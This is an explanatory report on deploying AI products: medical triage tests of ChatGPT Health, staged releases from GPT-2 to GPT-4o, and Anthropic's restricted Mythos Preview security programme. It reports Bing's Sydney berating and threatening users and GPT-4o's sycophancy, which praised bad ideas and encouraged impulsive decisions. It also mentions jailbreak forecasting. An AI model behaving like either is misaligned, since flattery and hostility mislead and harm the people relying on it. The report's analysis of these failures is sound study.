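Free text now made the emergency results look much worse, partly because of the scoring. Two AI judges had to assign each written answer to one of the four levels. In every "missed" emergency written in a patient's voice, they had scored the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient with no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered such advice safe, and also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

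The experiment makes it hard to treat 52% as a stable measure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is reliable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get the product in their region, so they tested other models through the API. They also used only one of the 16 variations of each vignette. In the published data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the same four emergency prompts, or 25%, compared with 17% for the other models. Four answers are far too few to say whether it was worse. Nobody could test the suicide banner through the API, because it is part of the ChatGPT app.

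Both sides are guessing about what happens after the first message. A follow-up question might reveal the decisive symptom, or the patient might misunderstand it or give up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which researchers script the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask follow-up questions before giving advice.

Later benchmarks give some idea of how much the missing information matters. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), models with triage instructions were right in 67% of rounds when they had enough information and 34% when they didn't. An app could call in a person if a chatbot reported lower confidence when it was about to make a serious mistake, but the evidence that chatbots do this is mixed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed. In *ELICITED*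 (2026), an interactive test built on health records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they badly underestimated how urgently a patient needed care.

### The same cases put to a tool for doctors

OpenEvidence is an AI tool for physicians that looks up medical sources before it answers. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Two of these researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

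OpenEvidence missed 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, and all of its misses came from vignettes without test results. A friend's or relative's remark made no significant difference. OpenEvidence was no better than ChatGPT Health with patients who could stay at home, sending 68.0% of them to unnecessary care, compared with 64.8%. It declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all for milder cases where the prompt gave only symptoms.

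The test can't show that restricting a medical tool to professionals makes it safer, because no professional took part. The researchers typed a patient's message into a doctor's tool and scored the reply, so they compared two pieces of software. The products differ in their underlying models and in how they find information, and the researchers tested them at different times. The result also depends on the same four emergency vignettes.

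With the original prompts, the general-purpose models in the table missed 17% of the emergencies, close to OpenEvidence's 12.5%, even though anyone can use them and they weren't built for doctors. This suggests that a low rate of missed emergencies doesn't depend on restricting public access, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of variations.

Limiting chatbots to professionals might also help because a doctor can examine the patient, order the missing blood test and ignore a bad answer. But doctors can trust a tool too much. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare patients who use a chatbot alone with patients whose doctor or nurse uses one, and count how many in each group get the right care in time.

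### From the waitlist to general release

OpenAI had changed Health considerably by the time it opened the product to American adults in July. The Mount Sinai team had tested a version of GPT-5 mini, but free users now had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT could also now draw on a person's connected records in any conversation, with their permission. Doctors had tested the new version for OpenAI before its release.

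The company also reported far better results. At the launch briefing, its vice-president for health products, Ashley Alexander, said that its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, so they can't be compared directly with the February study. They may well reflect a real improvement, but even a 1% miss rate would mean 1,000 missed emergencies in every 100,000. That same week, a man in Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators found it safe.

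Alexander answered that hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online, and many can't get timely care. OpenAI's data partly support this. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and Americans who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital send it about 580,000 healthcare messages a week. These figures show demand, but they don't measure whether people made better decisions than they would have with a search engine or a nurse on the phone. The Mount Sinai study didn't measure that either, since it compared the chatbot only with the doctors' agreed answers.

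The need for advice at night is also a weaker argument against testing Health before launch than it seems, because people could already ask ordinary ChatGPT about a fever at two in the morning. Delaying Health would mainly have made them wait for the connection to their records and the extra privacy protections.

An outside test would not have had to take long either. The Mount Sinai team collected its 960 main responses in three days, though writing the cases and agreeing on the answers took more work. A regulator with the power to refuse the product would then have had a hard decision to make about the asthma cases, on which even doctors disagreed. The suicide banner would have been much easier to judge, because it disappeared when a patient added normal blood results. A reviewer could have told OpenAI to fix that before anyone joined from the waitlist.

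## Staged release from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model to a few people, or in a weaker form, to find problems before the full release. The waitlist for ChatGPT Health was one example. Developers have worked this way since 2019, and some have published what they found. The results are mixed. In the two best-known failures, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, testers noticed something wrong before the launch, but the companies went ahead. Microsoft apparently did so because nobody in charge had read the complaints.

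### How a stage works

The developer first chooses who gets the model. A small group is easy to monitor, but it should resemble later users. Employees and invited academics seldom try to mass-produce propaganda or come to depend on a chatbot for company, so a month without problems among them is weak evidence that the general public will have none.

Next, the developer decides what would stop the release from expanding. With a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, one confirmed case of a dangerous dose might halt the expansion until engineers have fixed the cause. It helps to write this rule down before the trial starts, because by the end the company has often promised a launch date and a doubtful result can look acceptable.

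During the trial, the developer monitors use through automated filters, users' reports and staff who read samples of conversations. Then someone with the authority to say no decides whether to admit more people, wait or withdraw the model. Each expansion brings in a larger and less familiar group, so the developer has to repeat these steps.

*Staged release*, a forum post about how AI companies should use the practice, explains that for GPT-2 the term meant releasing a less powerful version before the full one. For models that stay on the developer's servers, it can now also mean admitting fewer users or leaving out features such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data).

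### What a trial of a given size can catch

Suppose a fault occurs on average once in m uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − 1/m, and the chance that n uses in a row go well is that number multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 39% chance of appearing in a trial of 50,000 uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer needs about 300,000 uses. As a rule of thumb, a rare fault that occurs once in m uses requires a trial of about 3m uses for the same 95% chance. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if each used it just once a week, the one-in-100,000 fault would occur about 12,000 times a week.

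The developer also has to find out that the fault occurred. If only one case in ten reaches it, the fault is in effect ten times rarer:

| Uses in the trial | Chance that the fault occurs | Chance that the developer hears of it, if one case in ten reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

This matters when a trial finds nothing. If the developer initially puts the probability that the model has this fault at 50%, then 300,000 uses without a reported case lower it to about 5%, provided every case would have reached the developer. If only one in ten would have, the probability falls only to 43%. A company that has seen no problems may therefore have learned a lot or almost nothing, depending on how likely it was to hear about them.

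Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if it didn't do so in the test. With 1,000 prompts, the researchers compare the riskiest 1% with the riskiest 0.1%, then extend the trend to the riskiest 0.001%, or about one prompt in 100,000. The results from 100 failed jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) can therefore help predict whether any of 100,000 similar ones would work. The forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test prompts. Researchers also have to know which behaviour to look for, and not knowing this was a large part of the problem with GPT-4o.

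### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 continued text that a person had begun. In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use the model to deceive others, so the company released smaller versions first. It released one with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases were meant to leave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

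In August OpenAI said that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest model. It didn't say how bad either would have to be. Of the four partners, Cornell was studying how easily the models could fool readers, the Middlebury Institute how extremists could use them, the University of Oregon their biases, and the University of Texas whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model.

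In Cornell's first results, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious. In November, it published Cornell's credibility scores for three sizes of the model, which were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. Comparing sizes was a sensible use of the staged release, because testing the full model alone could not have shown how little it added. However, the larger increase in credibility came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August.

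Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a practical system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a website with a million human-written comments, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would flag 50,000, while one that wrongly flagged 0.1% would flag 1,000. OpenAI released the full model anyway, along with the detector.

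OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is encouraging, but OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies of the published weights, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

A student project shows how easily misuse could have escaped notice. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss describes a program that used the smallest GPT-2 model to write comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Over four days in late October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest model, the program submitted 1,001 comments to a federal website, 55% of all comments on the plan. Weiss then withdrew them and asked 108 people to tell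 a sample of them from human comments. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. Weiss was testing the website and meant no harm, so the experiment doesn't show how often propagandists used GPT-2. But if a propagandist had done the same thing, OpenAI's evidence might have looked much the same.

Other developers' progress also limited how long staging could work. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models. Some developers, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI, cooperated by staging their own releases in a similar way. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the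 approach partly as practice, saying that the field had few examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

### DALL·E 2: a thousand new users a week

OpenAI kept its image generator, DALL·E 2, on its own servers, so it could see much more of how people used it. In February 2022, the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users, and OpenAI agreed. An article in the AI Incident Database describes an early group of about 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, who could use DALL·E 2 only for non-commercial purposes.

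By 18 May 2022, users had made more than 3 million images with DALL·E 2. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged as possible rule violations fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist and hoped to speed up as it gained confidence.

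Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could count violations, and it confirmed fewer than one per 6,000 images. The count left out images that its filters failed to flag and those that nobody downloaded or shared. It also came from a preview that had begun with people OpenAI trusted. Someone who wanted to make fake photographs of a politician had little reason to wait in a queue when the first users were professors and illustrators. The rate is therefore probably fair for the preview but a poor guide to how often the public would break the rules.

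The preview was more useful for studying bias, because ordinary users encounter bias without looking for it. OpenAI already knew that DALL·E 2 had inherited biases from its training data. Early users flagged examples, which OpenAI used to develop and test a change for prompts such as "firefighter" that didn't specify race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. During the preview, OpenAI also began to reject uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and made its filters more accurate. A few hundred users can find a bias that appears in one of every ten pictures of a firefighter, and developers can check whether a fix works before millions of people use the product.

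### Bing: complaints from India

Microsoft tested its chatbot for much longer before most people heard of it. It began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot was rude. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found that the bot had argued with the user, kept bringing up an imaginary battle between its creator and another AI, and told the user, "I do not need or want your feedback."

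Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that a customer service representative replied by asking whether the complaint was about Bing. Fortune (2023) could not independently confirm that the bot's messages were authentic, but found them similar to those Americans received a few months later.

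Microsoft launched the new Bing with a waitlist in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes months of attempts before the launch to make the underlying model, GPT-4, produce harmful answers, followed by similar tests of the chatbot itself. Microsoft also had an AI program play the user in simulated conversations, and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones at a scale human reviewers could not have managed.

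Even so, Bing soon made threats and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some cases. This is a clear example of a company treating its failure to detect a problem as evidence that there was none. However, Microsoft said the Indian tests had used earlier models, so the November complaint may not have been about the version it launched.

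The February preview did reveal the problem, but in public. After a week of testing with users in more than 169 countries, Microsoft reported that 71% had given Bing's answers a thumbs up. It also found that in chats of 15 or more questions, the bot could become repetitive or drift into a tone its designers hadn't intended. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft suggested that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft then limited the number of exchanges in each chat.

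The detection formula assumes that any use could reveal the fault, but some faults appear only in long chats. Suppose that one chat in 100 reaches 15 questions, and one in 100 of those turns hostile. The fault then affects one chat in 10,000, and a trial of 30,000 typical chats has a 95% chance of producing an example. If testers ask only five questions per chat, 30,000 chats will produce none. Each release stage therefore needs people who use the product as the public will, including a few who chat for two hours.

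### GPT-4o: a fault that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed for a different reason. The company had plenty of evidence before the launch, and most of it was favourable.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For the new one, it added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people. GPT-4o became sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, validated doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

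Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, learned from four employees that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the same version, known inside the company as HH, and thought it felt off.

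The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testers who found the behaviour "slightly" off but were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed its testers' doubts.

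Adding more users to the A/B test would probably have made this mistake more likely. The test measured approval, and training had already given approval too much weight, so the new version scored well because of its fault. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy that might have contradicted the result, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also had no rule that would have stopped the update. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company used its tests of other misbehaviour mainly to track progress.

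OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A hospital or school could hardly have acted so quickly, and OpenAI could not have reversed the update if users had downloaded the model's weights.

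But the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, though less so than the one people were mocking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the last couple of updates had both had this problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI was also slow to look for more serious harm. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. After replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. ChatGPT may not have caused their symptoms, since many people have such conditions anyway. But at that rate, a trial with 50,000 ordinary users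 would include about 35 people showing these signs, so the company could have noticed them without a bigger trial if it had looked.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to the judgement of people who try a model by hand, and add tests for sycophancy. Before some launches, it planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers to try the model and give direct feedback. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the rolled-back update in advance because it expected the change to be small.

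The first of these promises would have made the most difference in April, because it gives some weight to the testers' unease. The alpha phase could also help, because volunteers can write that the model praised a terrible plan, which they can't do with a thumbs-up button. However, people who volunteer to test ChatGPT may like it more than most.

These promises depend on the company accepting a worse commercial result when its testers object. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year, so the company was still trying to raise the number that had helped HH win.

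### What customers look for in 2026

Developers now often let a few business customers try a model shortly before launch. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group got access to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, days before everyone else, and their comments helped the company decide which version to release.

The customers had prepared their own tests. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tested the model on its benchmark of legal work, where it scored 90.2%, and asked experienced lawyers to try it. Shopify, an online retail platform, had the model translate a large software library from one programming language to another. At bolt.new, which helps people build apps, the staff avoided sharing their first impressions so they wouldn't influence one another. A hospital committee could easily take the same precaution.

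These companies mainly wanted to know what the model did well, where it failed and whether they could offer it to their own customers on launch day. They are well placed to judge this because they have real work to give it and have seen earlier models fail at the same tasks. An engineer at Lovable, another app-building company, described "a race to discover the new rough edges". But they had only a few days, and nobody in Anthropic's account was testing whether the model helped criminals or upset vulnerable people. The account is also marketing. It mentions some unfavourable feedback, but most of its examples show people being impressed.

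So a customer preview tests something narrower than a safety trial does. Its purpose also differs from that of Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview later in 2026, which was meant to give defenders time. The customers could refuse to put Opus 4.6 in their own products, but Anthropic decided whether to launch it.

### Whether small steps leave anything to find

*Staged release* argues that releasing a model in stages usually adds little, because a new model is seldom much more capable than the one before. It says a developer that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, protects the model against jailbreaks and monitors its use would gain almost nothing from a limited release. The post accepts that no company yet does all of this well, and that staging will matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. One reader replied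 that the argument holds only if the new model also lacks weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would reveal.

OpenAI starts from a similar premise but is more favorable to deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to advance in a sudden leap. OpenAI now expects steady progress, in which people can learn from each system about the next. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI when it released GPT-2, disputed this history on X. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that OpenAI was already following the approach it now recommends when it released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step.

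The GPT-2 case partly supports sceptics of staged release. The last release raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points, and nobody showed that the earlier models had done much harm. But OpenAI could see little of what people did with those models, so the case is weaker evidence than it looks. The DALL·E 2 preview had few confirmed violations, but it helped OpenAI reduce a bias it already knew about.

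GPT-4o is much harder for them to explain. The April update was by ordinary measures a small step, one of a series of changes to a model that had been public for almost a year. OpenAI expected people to find it subtle, yet it changed how ChatGPT treated people enough for users to notice within a day. A model's manner can change a lot while its abilities barely change, so the size of an advance is a poor guide to how much a trial might find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures that tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had added safeguards.

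A defender of the post could fairly reply that it was mostly about misuse, which sycophancy isn't. In none of these cases did a release stage reveal a dangerous ability that careful testing had missed, and the sceptics may be right on that narrower point.

A slower public rollout could still have limited the damage from GPT-4o. If OpenAI had openly given the update to 1% of its weekly users, 5 million people would have had it, and someone would surely have asked about a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal café, and posted the answer. The other 495 million would have kept the older version while OpenAI worked out what had gone wrong. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users, and it gave their approval more weight than the concerns of the testers whose job was to notice problems.

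## Claude Mythos Preview: limited release to give defenders time

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because attackers could use the model to break into the same systems that defenders could use it to repair. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find security flaws in software, and work out how to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common, and called the effort Project Glasswing.

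Those organisations soon reported thousands of serious flaws. Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, where outsiders can count them.

### What the delay was for

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. That flaw was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic reported both flaws to the developers, who fixed them.

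An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws by scanning the same code. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this kind of lead an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can get one. The best models cost more to build each year, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people, so it would become more invasive and less effective.

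Toner would rather use the time to prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security and planning how to recover from a large attack. Holding back a release can lengthen the buffer, and so can better forecasts, because they let people start preparing earlier. But if nobody prepares, the delay only postpones the harm. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in wide use much better at hacking.

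### From a suspected flaw to a repair

Companies in Glasswing mostly scanned their own products, and they do not have to publish what they found. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. These scans provide the best public record of how the repairs went.

Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company's scans had produced 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. A person then has to reproduce each flaw and judge its severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had done this for 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated the severity. If the remaining flaws are similar, about 3,900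 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

For each confirmed flaw, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers then design and release a patch, and users install it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had sent 175 of the 530 reports without outside checks, at the maintainers' request. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

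### Two weeks, nine weeks and ninety days

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, but researchers customarily wait 90 days after finding a flaw to publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards, about nine weeks after it launched Glasswing. A two-week repair that began the day Glasswing launched would have been ready about seven weeks before Fable came out. But the 90 days would have run until 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable's release.

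The two-week average may also be too low. Fewer than one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch by then. If Anthropic averaged only the finished repairs, it left out the slower ones still under way.

Patching is also only one step in protecting users. Suppose a security firm takes three weeks to confirm a flaw and report it, the maintainers take two weeks to repair it, and hospitals that use the software take six weeks to install the new version. None of these delays is outrageous, but the hospitals are safe from the flaw only after eleven weeks, two weeks after Fable's release. Once the patch is out, it can also increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it, because it can show attackers where the flaw was. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* quotes Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calling a new patch "a complete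 blueprint" for an attack.

Defenders keep their head start after Fable's release only if its safeguards hold. Anthropic designed them to block cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. If they hold, the head start lasts until someone releases a similar model without them, which Anthropic estimated in June could happen as early as December 2026. If they fail, defenders had about nine weeks, not counting the time gained when the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 2 June, about a week before it released Fable, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

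### Schneier's objections and the later figures

Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data". He complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

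Anthropic had already given three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people making the fixes were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first explanation can be checked against later figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. These totals cover flaws of every severity, so they are larger than the 530 reports and 75 patches above.

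| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. This bound is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Still, the early date can explain only part of the shortfall, and overload probably explains more. Between the two dates, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the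 backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

Maintainers won't need to patch everything on the list. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without the usual outside check, and some will be false alarms. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, only about 17% of the suspected flaws, and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic gives the most serious ones priority, so the others may be less reliable. The 94% also includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

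Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, called the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared this with Anthropic's figures and found that 217 was the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repairs because it also includes flaws that maintainers patched without answering the report.

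Garrity also treated some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that the headline total was too high, but they are weak evidence about the harm from waiting. VulnCheck provided some better evidence for Garrity's concern in September, when it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

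VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity took this as evidence that the danger was overstated, but attackers would also exploit few of these flaws if Glasswing was working and developers were repairing them in time.

Anthropic partly addresses Schneier's complaint about secrecy by publishing a hash, a code computed from a flaw's details, for every flaw it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same hash and that Anthropic hasn't changed its account in the meantime. Outsiders still can't judge a hidden flaw's severity, and the hashes don't cover flaws that other companies found in their own products.

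The evidence favours Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better than other models. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of work, but Schneier's post includes no comparison showing otherwise. He was right that other models can do useful work of this kind. Anthropic itself wrote that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws.

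### More findings than maintainers can handle

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Cornelißen recounts that after hours of checking, only one held up, as a low-severity flaw. Anthropic later sent curl more reports from a scanner that projects can opt into. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of these, of which it had rejected 19, rated six as low severity and left nine undecided. Curl may not be typical, but volunteers on any project have to read false reports as carefully as true ones. In October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many reports from all sources.

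Anthropic's initial spending may have contributed to this imbalance. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but the model could already find flaws faster than people could check them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company added $35 million in credits in August, partly for patching open-source projects. If Toner is right, money for repairs would have done more good in April, when more of the buffer was left.

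Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a security tool that used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. The open-source figures therefore probably understate how much Glasswing's corporate partners repaired.

It is hard to say by how much. In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. In October, it reported that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Its own open-source scans had found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The partner figures came from a survey that only some partners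 answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners who had found many flaws may have been more likely to reply. The counts also don't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

### Who got the model

Anthropic chose the recipients. It gave access to named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Starting with companies like these is reasonable, because one repair by Apple can protect customers who have never heard of Mythos. But several of the partners also sell security products, so early access may have given them a commercial advantage.

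The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, was not among the first recipients. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in April that CISA couldn't use the model. The National Security Agency was already using it, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, so it might have struggled to make much use of early access anyway. It got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model. Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* reports that CISA was scanning federal code with Mythos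 by July.

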